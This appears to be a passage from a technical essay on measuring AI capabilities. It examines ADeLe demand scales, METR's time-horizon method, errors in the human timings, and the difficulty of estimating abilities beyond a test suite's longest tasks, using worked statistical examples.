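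Changing the rater changes the scale on which abilities are measured. Zhou and colleagues regard the method as independent of the particular model, as long as the rater is good enough. Their results with DeepSeek-V3 support this for predictions, which were about as accurate as with GPT-4o, though the small Llama model was somewhat worse. But similar accuracy does not guarantee similar ability estimates. If one rater's levels were all half a level higher than another's, the predictions would be equally good, but every ability estimate would differ by half a level. Comparing results from two raters therefore requires a set of common items to link their scales. An open-weight rater such as DeepSeek-V3 has a practical advantage because anyone can keep a copy and use the same model years later.

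GPT-4o also affected which items stayed in the battery, because the last round of cleaning removed those whose marking was uncertain for its answers. Another system's answers would have produced a slightly different battery. Zhou and colleagues write that their values are completely independent of other tasks and AI systems. This is true of a system measured with the finished battery, but the battery itself depends partly on GPT-4o. That influence is fixed, though, which is an improvement on a scale that changes whenever a new model is released.

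### Items with several demands

The number of items left after selection varies widely. For Llama-3.1-405B, the applied science slice has 7,023 items, while the verbal expression slice has only 290, with only one of them at level 5. Under the verbal expression rubric, most multiple-choice questions are level 1 because the answer is just a letter, and AI benchmarks contain many such questions.

Few of the surviving items test only one ability. A natural-science item at level 4 may also need logic at level 4, which can lower the estimate of natural-science ability. Suppose a system has an ability of 4 on both scales and must meet both demands to succeed. It solves half of the level-4 items that need only natural science, but a quarter of those that also need logic at level 4. A battery of the first kind would put its natural-science ability at 4. A battery of the second kind would give a much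 lower value, because with a slope of 1, a 25% success rate at level 4 corresponds to an ability of about 2.9.

The method places an item rated 5 in logic and at most 2 on every other scale at level 5 of the logic curve. It places an item rated 5 on all 18 scales at the same level, although the second item should be far harder for any system. The second item also appears in the other 17 curves, so a single success or failure on it raises or lowers all 18 ability estimates.

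Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their slices depend on how demands are correlated in the battery, and that the estimates may be poorly calibrated when items are impure, meaning that more than one demand is above zero. They chose this approach because the alternatives need items that do not exist. Eighteen scales with six levels each have about 100 trillion combinations, too many to test. Using only pure items would discard nearly the whole battery. They hope that future benchmarks will supply purer items.

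ADeLe-Light is a smaller battery of 6,179 items, made by thinning out items with nearly identical ratings. It gives ability profiles similar to those from the full battery, so the results do not depend on having many near-duplicates. But both batteries draw on the same 20 benchmarks and have similar combinations of demands, so this is little evidence of what would happen with a battery in which, say, items required hard science but not hard logic.

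### Uneven profiles

The problem is worst for systems that are very good at one thing and very bad at another. For example, a system with an ability of 6 in formal science and 1 in natural science might fail an item rated 4 in formal science and 3 in natural science because it lacks the physics knowledge. The failure lowers its estimated ability in formal science, even though the weakness is in natural science, because formal science has the higher rating. The natural science estimate doesn't change, because an item doesn't count towards an ability when another demand is rated higher.

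The effect can be large. With a slope of 1, this system should solve 88% of items whose only demand is level 4 in formal science. It has a 12% chance of meeting a level 3 demand in natural science, so it solves about 10% of items that have both demands. If a fifth of the items at level 4 in formal science have both, its success rate at that level is about 73%, which corresponds to an ability of 5 instead of 6.

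How often this happens depends on the systems. Many language models have fairly even profiles, and for these the highest demand usually determines the outcome. But evaluators care most about models with uneven profiles, and the method makes those profiles look more even than they are.

A measurement layout handles this case better because it estimates all the abilities together. Since the system fails other items that need natural science, a layout would attribute this failure to natural science too. But a layout with 18 abilities would need assumptions about how they combine. Zhou and colleagues avoid most of these assumptions by looking at one scale at a time. Their predictions of success, however, use all of an item's ratings at once, so the flaw is more in the profile than in the predictions.

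### Why keep 18 correlated scales?

The demands overlap. Across the battery, the scale for concepts and abstraction correlates at more than 0.8 with logical reasoning and with one of the metacognition scales. All other correlations are lower. Fewer scales would predict almost as well. Using only the six most useful of the 19 numbers lowered the area under the ROC curve by 0.01 to 0.03 on average. With 11 broader scales, the area was 0.825, compared with 0.84 for the full set.

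Zhou and colleagues keep two scales separate whenever many conceivable tasks would need a lot of one ability and little of the other, even if the scales correlate so strongly in the present data that a psychologist might well merge them. They do this so that the choice of scales does not depend on the population of models tested. They argue that until 2024 the reasoning scales might not have separated language models very well, because few models worked through problems at length. An analyst who had dropped those scales as uninformative would have missed the main change of 2025. The most useful scales also differ between families of models. Natural-science knowledge and spatial reasoning were among the five best predictors for the DeepSeek models, but neither was in the top five for OpenAI's or Meta's.

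This is a good reason to keep the scales, but a weaker reason to trust small differences between a system's abilities on two of them. If nearly every item that is hard in abstraction is also hard in logic, the two ability estimates depend on many of the same answers, and a system that was good at one and poor at the other would be difficult to spot. Only items that are hard in one but not the other can fix this, and Zhou and colleagues say such items are possible but not plentiful.

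The list is not final either. It has no scales for vision, robotics or most kinds of navigation, and none for propensities (what a system tends to do, rather than what it can do). One of the paper's secondary authors writes in *Recent progress on the science of evaluations* that extending the scales to propensities is particularly exciting because it could help with safety testing.

The selection rule makes it hard to guarantee that new scales will leave the old results intact, as they are supposed to. Suppose somebody adds a planning scale, and a natural-science item at level 4 turns out to have a planning demand of 5. Natural science is no longer the item's highest demand, so the item leaves the natural-science slice. If many items leave, every system's measured natural-science ability will change, even though no system has answered a new question. Evaluators can avoid this by keeping the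 old slices for the old scales, but those slices would then include items known to be hard for another reason.

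## Scales anchored in human performance

A rubric can describe what a level-5 item requires, but the description does not specify how much harder the item is than one at level 4. Human performance can provide a unit of difficulty, such as the time a skilled person needs to complete an item or the share of people who can solve it. The resulting scale depends heavily on which people are chosen and little, if at all, on other AI systems.

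### The time horizon

The best-known scale of this kind is the 50% time horizon, proposed by Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) at METR, a research non-profit that evaluates AI systems. A system's 50% time horizon is the time people typically need for tasks that the system has a 50% chance of completing. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about 50 minutes, and the horizons of leading systems had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

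By early 2026 the test had about 230 tasks in 80 families of similar tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest up to 30 hours. Each AI system attempts each task several times, and a program marks each attempt as a success or a failure. In a research note of March 2026, METR gives the formula for the chance of success:

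P = 1 / (1 + exp(−slope × (ln horizon − ln human time)))

This is the usual logistic curve, with the logarithm of human time as the difficulty and the logarithm of the horizon as the ability. Take a system with a horizon of two hours and a slope of 0.6. Its predicted success rate is 70% on half-hour tasks, 50% on two-hour tasks and 30% on eight-hour tasks. The horizon for any other success rate p follows from the same curve:

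p-horizon = 50% horizon × (1/p − 1)^(1/slope)

For p = 80%, the bracketed term is 1/4. With a slope of 0.6, the 80% horizon is then about a tenth of the 50% horizon, or 12 minutes.

METR estimates only two numbers for each system, its horizon and its slope. It chooses the values that make the system's successes and failures most probable. It weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size, so a family of 16 similar tasks counts as much as four unrelated ones. METR fits each system separately, so adding a new release to its chart doesn't move the existing points.

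The horizon is therefore population-independent, but it still depends on the tasks. When METR left out the 15% of tasks that are public, the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 12 hours to about 7, mainly because the system had done very well on a few public research tasks. AI systems also affect which tasks get built. Thomas Kwa, writing for METR in January 2026, says that its staff mostly build tasks that current systems fail but may be able to do within a year or two.

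Fitting each system separately makes its horizon sensitive to occasional failures on very short tasks that should be trivial for it. A logistic curve can fit those failures only by becoming flatter, which usually moves a strong system's 50% point to longer tasks. When METR changed Opus 4.6's results so that it solved every task shorter than 15 minutes, its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better.

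One remedy is to give all systems the same slope. Of the alternatives METR tried, this best predicted results on task families left out of the fit. But a common slope makes each system's horizon depend partly on the other systems' results. This effect is probably small, since adding one system would hardly change a slope fitted to twenty.

### Whose time counts

METR pays people to attempt the tasks and times them, generally giving them the same instructions and tools as the AI systems. It then takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. If three people need one, two and four hours, the recorded time is two hours, rather than the ordinary average of 2 hours 20 minutes. Kwa estimates that using ordinary averages would lengthen the averaged times by about 25%.

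The people are skilled professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average, and most of them attended one of the world's top 100 universities, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. They start each task with little background knowledge of it, so METR advises reading a two-hour task as two hours of work for a new hire or a freelancer. An employee who already knew the project would be faster, and Kwa notes that the top engineers at AI companies would be too.

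If such employees needed a third of the recorded time on every task, a horizon of two hours would become 40 minutes and every prediction of success would stay the same. But familiarity probably saves far more time in debugging a large system than in writing a short script, so using their times would also change which tasks count as long.

METR leaves failed attempts out of the mean, which can bias the recorded times. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper*, by a contributor to the task suite, gives a hypothetical example. One task takes people anywhere from 1 to 10 hours and another takes 1 to 100, with all durations equally likely. If everyone gives up after 10 hours, the successful attempts at the two tasks look the same, so both tasks get the same recorded time.

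Kwa's reason for leaving failures out is that people often failed for reasons unrelated to the length of the task. If METR treated a failure after six hours as evidence that the task takes more than six hours, the recorded times would rise. Leaving all failures out probably makes the times too short, and counting them all this way probably makes them too long. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, put the effect on the horizons at 28% to 47%.

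The failures also mean that people have their own characteristic curve, which METR's fixed 50% threshold does not account for. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* defines a system's horizon as the task length at which its curve crosses the human curve. Horizons defined this way doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for METR's horizons over the same period.

Geometry can explain part of that difference. Suppose the human curve has a slope of 0.4 and reaches 50% at four hours, and an AI system has a slope of 0.6 and a 50% horizon of two hours. The curves cross at half an hour. If the system's 50% horizon doubles to four hours, the crossing also moves to four hours, which is eight times as far. Two curves with similar slopes meet at a shallow angle, so a small shift in one of them moves the crossing a long way. The faster trend is a legitimate estimate of when AI becomes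 as reliable as these particular people, but it is fragile because it also depends on how steeply their success fell with task length.

### Errors in the human times

Two people with similar skills can take very different amounts of time to do the same task. Using tasks with several successful attempts, METR calculated that about 80% of single timings are within a factor of 3 of the task's true length. Under METR's noise model, averaging four attempts would reduce that factor to about 1.6.

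Many tasks have no usable timings, so a researcher estimates their length, sometimes after consulting an expert. METR checked these estimates on tasks that people had also completed, and about 80% were within a factor of 4. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that 29% of the tasks have an expert's estimate instead of timings. The share is much higher among the longest tasks, where METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. METR's next major update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), adds tasks with far longer estimated times, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

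Individual time estimates can be clearly wrong. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper* reports that METR's data listed the easy version of one task at 18 hours and the hard version at 10.

Random errors in recorded task times can bias horizon estimates in either direction. The tasks with the longest recorded times are likely to include many overestimates, just as the highest scores in an exam include many lucky ones. A strong system that solves these tasks gets credit for longer tasks than it completed, which makes its 50% horizon too long. The 80% horizon tends to be too short because it is sensitive to long tasks recorded as short, which produce failures in a part of the curve where the system should nearly always succeed.

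METR tried two corrections. It first capped every recorded time at eight hours, because several tasks probably take at least that long but recorded times above eight hours are less trustworthy. This lowered the 50% horizons of recent systems by 10% to 15%.

The second correction is called SIMEX (for "simulate and extrapolate"). METR added random errors of various sizes to the human times, refitted the horizon on 200 altered data sets for each size, and plotted how the horizon changed. It then extended the trend backwards to estimate the horizon with no errors. For Opus 4.6, the trend implies that adding as much noise as the data already contain would lengthen the horizon by about 57%. Dividing the original 12 hours by 1.57 gives the corrected value of 7 hours 38 minutes.

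The simulated horizons varied widely around that trend. With that much extra noise, they ranged from no change to an increase of 150%, and METR could not rule out a true correction of anywhere from zero to 60% for the leading systems. The correction is somewhat more believable because it brought the estimates from different methods closer together. Before it, the version with a common slope gave Opus 4.6 a horizon more than three hours shorter than the standard version did, and afterwards the two were 13 minutes apart. For systems before Claude Opus 4.5, noise had made little difference to the 50% horizon.

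ErnestScribbler's reanalysis of 29 November 2026 included the uncertainty in the human times in the final results, which widened the confidence intervals of the horizons by 14%. A systematic error as large as the typical spread between people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a reported four hours could be as little as 1.7 hours or as much as 9.2. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

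The formula shows why the trend is much steadier than the levels. If every recorded time is twice the true one, every horizon is also doubled, and the ratio between an old system's horizon and a new one's stays the same. An error can change the doubling time only if it grows or shrinks with task length, and the wider the range of task lengths, the smaller the effect. METR's original tasks spanned a factor of about 10,000, or 13 doublings. If the times of the longest tasks were twice as inflated as those of the shortest, with a steady increase in between, the true number of doublings would be 12, and the doubling time would be about 8% longer than reported.

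That reassurance applies to the long-run trend and much less to any short stretch of it. Kwa reports a colleague's warning that the times for most of the longer tasks are estimated rather than measured, so a shared error in the estimates could make progress in 2025 look faster or slower than it was. ErnestScribbler describes another possible bias, which cannot be checked with the public data. If METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, the recorded times for those tasks are too short relative to the easy ones, and horizons have grown faster than the chart shows.

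### What equal multiples of time mean

METR's chart has a logarithmic scale, so going from 3 minutes to 30 looks like the same amount of progress as going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This is correct only if each tenfold increase in human time makes tasks harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested that assumption on 228 of METR's tasks and 26 AI systems. They replaced the logarithm of human time in the formula with a spline, a flexible curve, which they constrained never to fall as time increased.

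The fitted curve was close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. On average, a task that takes a person 25 minutes was barely harder for the AI systems than one that takes 3 minutes.

For example, suppose that AI difficulty rises by one unit for each tenfold increase in human time, except between 3 and 30 minutes, where it rises by only 0.2. A system with a horizon of 3 minutes then needs to gain only 0.2 units of ability to reach a horizon of 30 minutes, but another gain of 0.2 takes it only to 48 minutes. Its horizon grows tenfold in the first step and 1.6-fold in the second, even though its ability improves equally in both. Similarly, for a system with a horizon between 3 and 30 minutes, a small error in measured ability produces a large error in the horizon.

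Nguyen and Fithian also built a fuller version, in which each task has its own difficulty that human time only partly explains. On task families left out of the fit, both versions did better than the common-slope form of METR's method on all 12 measures of accuracy. Most of the gain came from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, roughly those of the GPT-4 era, and the new horizon estimates for some of these systems fell outside METR's original 95% intervals. The methods nearly agreed on the strongest systems, so the results change estimates of past AI progress more than estimates of its current level.

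The second version estimates an ability for each system as well as a horizon. When Nguyen and Fithian rescaled these abilities and compared them with METR's horizons, the two were almost identical, sharing 99.6% of their variation. The rescaled abilities matched METR's horizons better than the new horizons did. METR's straight-line method therefore seems to measure ability well but to convert it to the wrong number of minutes in part of the range. Readers can use METR's chart with little worry to judge whether one system is much better than another, but they should be more careful when using it to judge which tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long a system can do.

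This correction also makes the horizons somewhat less independent of the systems tested. Nguyen and Fithian estimated the curve from the results of all 26 systems together, so adding another generation of systems could change its shape and every system's horizon. Freezing the curve would prevent later systems from changing it, but it would still depend on the original 26, as with Fischer's weights.

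Human time also leaves much of a task's difficulty unexplained. In METR's example, GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A 50% horizon therefore depends partly on which tasks of that length are in the suite.

On METR's own tasks, human time is still a good guide overall to difficulty for AI systems, but the relationship is weaker elsewhere. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) predicted human times for 1,676 tasks from each task's difficulty for AI systems, and the rank correlation between predicted and actual times was only 0.42. The horizon also varies between kinds of work. Kwa reports horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight than for software.

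### Levels set by the world population

Time is a suitable measure for tasks that people can finish if they work long enough, but for many questions it is more natural to measure how many people can answer them at all. The ADeLe levels already rely on a rule of thumb that a tenth as many people can succeed at each step up. In *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) tried to turn that rule of thumb into a measurement, with the whole world population as the reference group.

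They convert the share p of the world's people who would solve an item into a level:

level = −log10(p / √10)

An item is at level 1 if 32% of people can solve it, at level 2 if 3.2% can, and at level 5 if about one person in 32,000 can. The factor of √10 puts each whole number in the middle of its band, so level 1 covers items that 10% to 100% of people can solve.

Romero and colleagues argue that a unit defined by human performance can be used to compare AI with people without circularity. They point out that one could take the average human foot as a unit of length and then measure both feet and other objects with it. This holds as long as the unit stays fixed. If better schooling raised an item's success rate from 3.2% to 10% and somebody recalibrated the scale, the item would drop by half a level. An AI system whose measured ability depended on such items would drop too, even if its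 answers stayed the same.

The practical obstacle is that nobody has set these questions to a random sample of humanity. Romero and colleagues collected text-only questions from five sources with published human results:

- PISA 2009, an international assessment of 15-year-olds (64 questions in mathematics, reading and science)
- TIMSS 2003 and 2011, which test mathematics and science in the fourth and eighth grades
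- ICAR, a public collection of reasoning tests (25 questions)
- the fluid intelligence test of UK Biobank, a large health study (13 questions in two minutes)
- ReliabilityBench, a set built for testing language models (401 questions, with results from people aged 19 to 78)

The researchers then asked language models to extrapolate from the people tested to a target population. The prompt contains the question and its answer, a description of the people who took it, their success rate, and a description of the target population. The model has to allow for differences in age, access to schooling, language and health, and for how much people forget after leaving school, and then reply with a single percentage. Five successors and competitors of GPT-4o served as estimators, each with 27 wordings of the prompt.

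No one can check the models' estimates for the world population, so the team tested a smaller extrapolation. They gave the models the success rate of one subgroup, such as women or younger participants, and asked for the rate among everyone who took the test. On ICAR, GPT-5 Chat's estimates were off by 3 percentage points on average, whereas the subgroup rates themselves were off by nearly 7. Its estimates correlated with the true rates at 0.98, compared with 0.95 for the subgroup rates.

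The models' estimates were poor on TIMSS, with an average error of 12 to 16 points and correlations between about 0.5 and 0.7. The subgroups' unadjusted rates correlated with the full results at about 0.83, so the models' adjustments made the ordering of the questions worse. TIMSS covers dozens of countries and is much closer to the intended use than ICAR is. Romero and colleagues acknowledge that errors grew with cultural distance and that language models have Western biases, but they think better models and data could close the gap.

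Even the good result comes from a weak test. The subgroup is part of the full sample, which guarantees some agreement between the two rates. Extrapolating from women to all participants in one study is also a far smaller step than extrapolating from 15-year-old pupils in 2009 to everyone alive today.

The team then compared the world estimates with the rated demand levels. For each scale, they took the dominant slice, as Zhou and colleagues did, averaged the estimated levels at each rated level, and fitted a straight line. The line would have a slope of 1 if the tenfold rule were right. A slope of m means that each additional rated level divides the number of people who succeed by 10^m, a factor the team calls the scale's base.

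| Scale | Base | Drop in the share of people who succeed, from level 1 to level 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | about 32 | about 33,000-fold |
| Attention | about 17 | about 4,900-fold |
| Metacognition | about 6.7 | about 300-fold |
| Knowledge | about 5.1 | about 130-fold |
| Comprehension and expression | about 1 | almost none |
| Spatial reasoning | about 1 | almost none |

If the table is accurate, raw levels can't be compared across scales. If a system were at level 4 in both volume and knowledge, far fewer people would match it in volume than in knowledge. Romero and colleagues propose moving levels up or down on the scales that deviate most and writing harder items where the top levels were too easy.

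The individual bases are too uncertain for that. A base of 1 would mean that people succeed equally often at every rated level, which is hard to believe of comprehension. Scales with few hard items are especially unreliable, and the one for understanding other minds had a negative slope, which would mean that more people can solve the harder items. Guessing may also flatten the lines, because people can guess the answer to a four-option question, so the formula can't place it much above level 1, however hard it is. School tests contain hardly any questions that only one pupil in a thousand can answer, so there is very little human evidence for the upper levels.

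One group of researchers obtained the human data to place people and AI systems on the same ADeLe scales, but judged the extrapolation to the whole world too fragile to rely on, a judgement the TIMSS results support. Instead, they used international success rates on 183 eighth-grade TIMSS questions, observed among pupils who sat the test. They defined a hypothetical pupil who solves every question that at least 20% of real pupils solved and fails the rest, then calculated this pupil's abilities much as they would an AI system's. The result represents a 13- or 14-year-old at about the top fifth of the range. Real pupils are less consistent, missing some easy questions and solving some hard ones, and the data were sufficient for only seven of the ten groups of scales.

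## Estimating ability beyond the hardest tested task

The hardest items on a scale set its upper limit. METR's 2026 suite stopped at tasks of about 30 hours, and the ADeLe rubrics stop at level 5. When a system succeeds at nearly everything below such a limit, its results provide little evidence of how far above it the system would still succeed. Ho and colleagues also point out that AI improves so fast that systems spend little time in the range where a benchmark can separate them.

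### Perfect and near-perfect records

Suppose a system solves all 20 items at difficulty 5, and the slope is 1. The maximum-likelihood estimate is the ability that makes this record most probable. The probability of 20 successes is about one in a million at ability 5, 38% at ability 8, 87% at ability 10 and 98% at ability 12. It keeps rising as ability increases, so the estimate is infinite.

An evaluator can still report 6.8 as a lower bound on ability, because a system below that level would solve all 20 items less than 5% of the time. This bound depends on the slope, and would be 5.9 with a slope of 2 or 8.6 with a slope of 0.5. The evaluator can express the same bound as a success rate without using the slope. If the items are independent, the system can solve at least 86% of items like these.

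A Bayesian fit such as the current Epoch Capabilities Index always gives a finite estimate, because its prior limits how high an ability can plausibly be. But when a model succeeds at every tested task, the prior largely determines how far the estimate is above the lower bound.

A few failures make the estimate finite without making it precise. The information that one item gives about a system's ability is

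information = a² × P × (1 − P),

where a is the slope and P the chance of success. The standard error of the ability is roughly one divided by the square root of the total information. With a slope of 1, an item that the system solves half the time gives 0.25 units, and one it solves 95% of the time gives 0.0475, about a fifth as much. A standard error of 0.4 takes 25 items of the first kind or about 130 of the second.

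*You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* applies this reasoning to Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026. The model succeeded 98% of the time on the suite's 82 tasks of up to four minutes, and according to the post, these results add practically no information. By the formula, the 82 tasks provide about as much information as six tasks that the model solves half the time.

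Running a system six times on each of 31 long tasks gives far less evidence than running it once on each of 186 different long tasks, because a system that has passed a task once will probably pass it again. Nguyen and Fithian calculate that if METR's repeated runs were independent given the task's length, a system would have all successes or all failures on about 60% of tasks, but the actual figure is 83%.

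### One success rate, two horizons

The formula for information treats the slope as known. METR has to estimate it, and at the edge of a test the slope matters enormously. Suppose the longest tasks in a suite take people 16 hours, and a system succeeds on 80% of them. Rearranging METR's curve gives

50% horizon = 16 hours × 4^(1/slope),

because a success rate of 80% means odds of 4 to 1. With a slope of 1, the horizon is 64 hours. With a slope of 0.5, it is 256 hours.

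| Human time | Success rate with slope 1 | Success rate with slope 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 99.6% | 97.0% |
| 1 hour | 98.5% | 94.1% |
| 4 hours | 94.1% | 88.9% |
| 16 hours | 80% | 80% |
| 64 hours | 50% | 67% |
| 256 hours | 20% | 50% |

The two curves agree exactly on the hardest tested tasks and differ by a few percentage points on the easy ones. If the suite has 40 one-hour tasks, the steep curve predicts 0.6 failures on them and the shallow curve predicts 2.4. So one or two extra failures on these tasks could move the estimate from a working week and a half to more than six working weeks.

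Easy tasks give almost no information about ability if the slope is known, but they strongly influence the slope when it has to be estimated. The post about the bigger boat is right that they cannot replace long tasks, but they can distort estimates of ability on very long tasks.

### Claude Opus 4.6

METR's March 2026 research note shows how much such choices mattered for Opus 4.6, which then had the longest measured horizon, at 11 hours 59 minutes. Its curve therefore depended more on assumptions than any other system's.

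METR saw the effect in the table above when it changed every failure on tasks under 15 minutes to a success. Opus 4.6's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to more than two hours. These figures imply that the slope rose from about 0.6 to about 0.9. Only Opus 4.6 lost much of its 50% horizon, probably because that horizon was closest to the length of the suite's longest tasks.

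METR tried about ten alternative fitting methods that are less sensitive to failures on very short tasks. One gives all systems the same slope. Another multiplies every predicted success rate by 0.995, since research on human reliability suggests that people fail even trivial tasks once in 100 or 200 attempts. Others replace the logistic with a curve that approaches 100% more slowly, or minimise squared errors, which reduces the effect of a surprising failure on the fit. The most flexible methods, such as a rolling average over tasks of similar length, assume almost nothing about the shape of the curve.

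Across the reasonable methods, the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 varied by a factor of about 1.5 and the 80% horizon by a factor of 2. Most alternatives shortened the 50% horizon, by up to 35% for recent systems. A factor of 1.5 is fairly mild, but a 12-hour horizon is still inside the tested range. The suite had some tasks longer than 12 hours to constrain the fitted curves, but none longer than 30 hours.

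When METR tested the methods by leaving out one task family at a time, the common slope did best, and several of the others, including the standard curve and one of the flexible ones, performed almost equally well. The test is useful evidence about predictions within the suite, but it can't establish which curve to extend beyond it. The tasks in the omitted families were no longer than those in the remaining ones, and two curves can fit equally well on tasks of up to 30 hours and then diverge on longer ones. Leaving out all the longest tasks together and predicting them from the shorter ones would be closer to the problem of extrapolating beyond the suite.

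The choice of tasks mattered more than the choice of curve. Leaving out the public tasks cut Opus 4.6's horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes but changed most other systems' horizons by only 5% to 10%. Nearly all of the drop for Opus 4.6 came from leaving out RE-Bench, a set of five machine-learning research tasks. On four of these tasks, the previous model, Claude Opus 4.5, had succeeded in 0%, 25%, 25% and 50% of its attempts, while Opus 4.6 succeeded in 86% on one and 100% on the other three. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR found no sign in simple checks that Opus 4.6 had memorised them.

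METR explains the difference by suggesting that Opus 4.6 is unusually good at tasks that consist of optimising something. If so, the higher figure is no more wrong than the lower one, because they describe different mixes of work. Which figure results depends on a handful of tasks. Also correcting the private-task figure for errors in the human times lowers it to between 5 hours 9 minutes and 5 hours 36 minutes, depending on the curve.

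METR also found that, until 3 March 2026, its fitting program had mistakenly applied a penalty that grew with the square of the slope, which made every curve a little too shallow. In the 16-hour example, lowering the slope from 1 to 0.9 lengthens the horizon from 64 hours to 75. Removing the penalty lowered recent systems' 50% horizons by up to 20%. The error made weak systems' horizons too short, because these systems fail most tasks and their 50% point tends to lie below most of the data. A penalty that pulls slopes towards their average would have been defensible, and METR found that predictions improved as it made such a penalty stronger. At the extreme, this penalty gives every system the same slope.

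*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the 95% interval for Opus 4.6 as 5.3 to 66 hours. METR calculates these intervals by resampling task families, tasks and attempts with replacement and refitting the curve each time. The interval therefore covers uncertainty from which tasks happened to be in the suite, which METR considers the main uncertainty, but not from the choice of curve or errors in the human times. It extends further above the estimate (a factor of 5.5) than below it (a factor of 2.3) because the suite had plenty of shorter tasks to rule out low values but few long ones to rule out high values, and none even half as long as the upper limit.

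In April, Lee (2026) wrote in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's chart might soon be obsolete. On 8 May, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to the chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours "are unreliable with our current task suite".

### What happened when METR added longer tasks

The obvious way to test an estimate near the edge of the tested range is to build a longer suite and measure the same system again. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, released in January 2026, comes closest to this. It raised the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Seven systems have estimates from both suites, given below in minutes.

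| System | Old suite (95% interval) | New suite | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 | +11% |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 | +55% |
| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 (44–144) | 101 | +18% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28–94) | 60 | +7% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 (4.0–16.1) | 3.6 | −57% |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 | −35% |

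Six of the seven new estimates fall inside the old intervals. The exception is the later GPT-4, which was far from the top of the suite's range. For Opus 4.5, the system nearest the top, the estimate rose by half an hour and the upper limit of its interval fell from 21 hours to 12.

This is encouraging but not a severe test. The two suites share 155 tasks, about 100 of them unchanged, so the new estimates were bound to resemble the old ones, whereas METR's intervals describe how far an estimate might move with an entirely new set of tasks. Both columns also date from before METR corrected the penalty on slopes. Opus 4.5's first estimate, at just under five hours, was shorter than the old suite's longest tasks, so it didn't require much extrapolation.

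Some of the changes in horizon were unrelated to task length. METR changed its testing software at the same time, and rerunning Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the old tasks with the new software raised its horizon from 122 minutes to 164. This increase was larger than the whole update's effect on four of the five strong systems in the table. METR found that the software had little effect on most systems, and it attributes the changes mainly to the tasks and to random variation between runs.

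The errors had a pattern. Estimates rose for all five systems with horizons of about an hour or more and fell for both versions of GPT-4. This shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the added tasks probably had a slightly different distribution of difficulty. So revising the tasks can change the slope of the trend even if each estimate stays within its interval, and any extrapolation from the trend will include that change.

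The second suite, which Kinniment and colleagues presented in November 2026, included much harder tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other recent systems can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks AI systems can finish has been doubling every 3.6 months. A result for GPT-6 Astra cannot directly confirm or refute an estimate for Opus 4.6. A direct test requires running Opus 4.6 or Mythos Preview on the new tasks and checking whether the result falls inside the old interval.

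The old estimate can be checked indirectly against a later model. Opus 4.6 came out in February, and GPT-6 Astra was available by September. If horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow nearly fourfold in seven months, so 12 hours becomes 46 and the private-task figure of 7 hours becomes 28. GPT-6 Astra's reported horizon of "about a work week", or 40 hours, lies between the two, so the old estimate was probably not wrong by a factor of five. The check is loose because the doubling time comes from the updated results and the work-week figure is secondhand.

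Forecasts of the horizon were less accurate. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the longest horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, with an 80th percentile of 40 hours. By March, after the Opus 4.6 result, the forecast had risen to more than 100 hours. A horizon of one working week (about 40 hours) in November is around the 80th percentile of the January forecast and well below the March one.

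### Whether difficulty keeps rising with time

Even a perfectly estimated slope may not hold past the end of a suite. Nguyen and Fithian see no prior reason to expect the nearly linear relation between the logarithm of human completion time and difficulty for AI to continue for longer tasks. It was almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes and could become flat or steep again beyond 30 hours, and a straight-line fit would not reveal the change.

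Cotra, who works at METR, gives a reason to expect flattening. Several people can't usefully split the debugging of one failing test, but a month-long software project usually breaks down into parts, and a project of several years nearly always does. In an extreme version of this argument, a system that reliably handled 80-hour tasks could make progress on projects of any size by splitting them up. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, since planning how to divide a six-month project might itself be a two-month task.

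METR's definition of a task treats a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, rather than a single 1,000-hour task. Real projects are harder to classify because their parts depend on each other to some degree.

In the 16-hour example with a slope of 1, the system succeeds on 62% of 40-hour tasks. If longer tasks were no harder, its success rate would never fall to 50%, and its horizon would be infinite. A slightly weaker system that succeeds on 49% of 40-hour tasks would have a horizon just under 40 hours. The gap between the two horizons would be almost useless as a measure of the gap in ability. One of Cotra's colleagues has suggested measuring very long tasks by the time a large team would need, so that at least work people can easily divide among themselves would not count as long.

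### ADeLe abilities above 5

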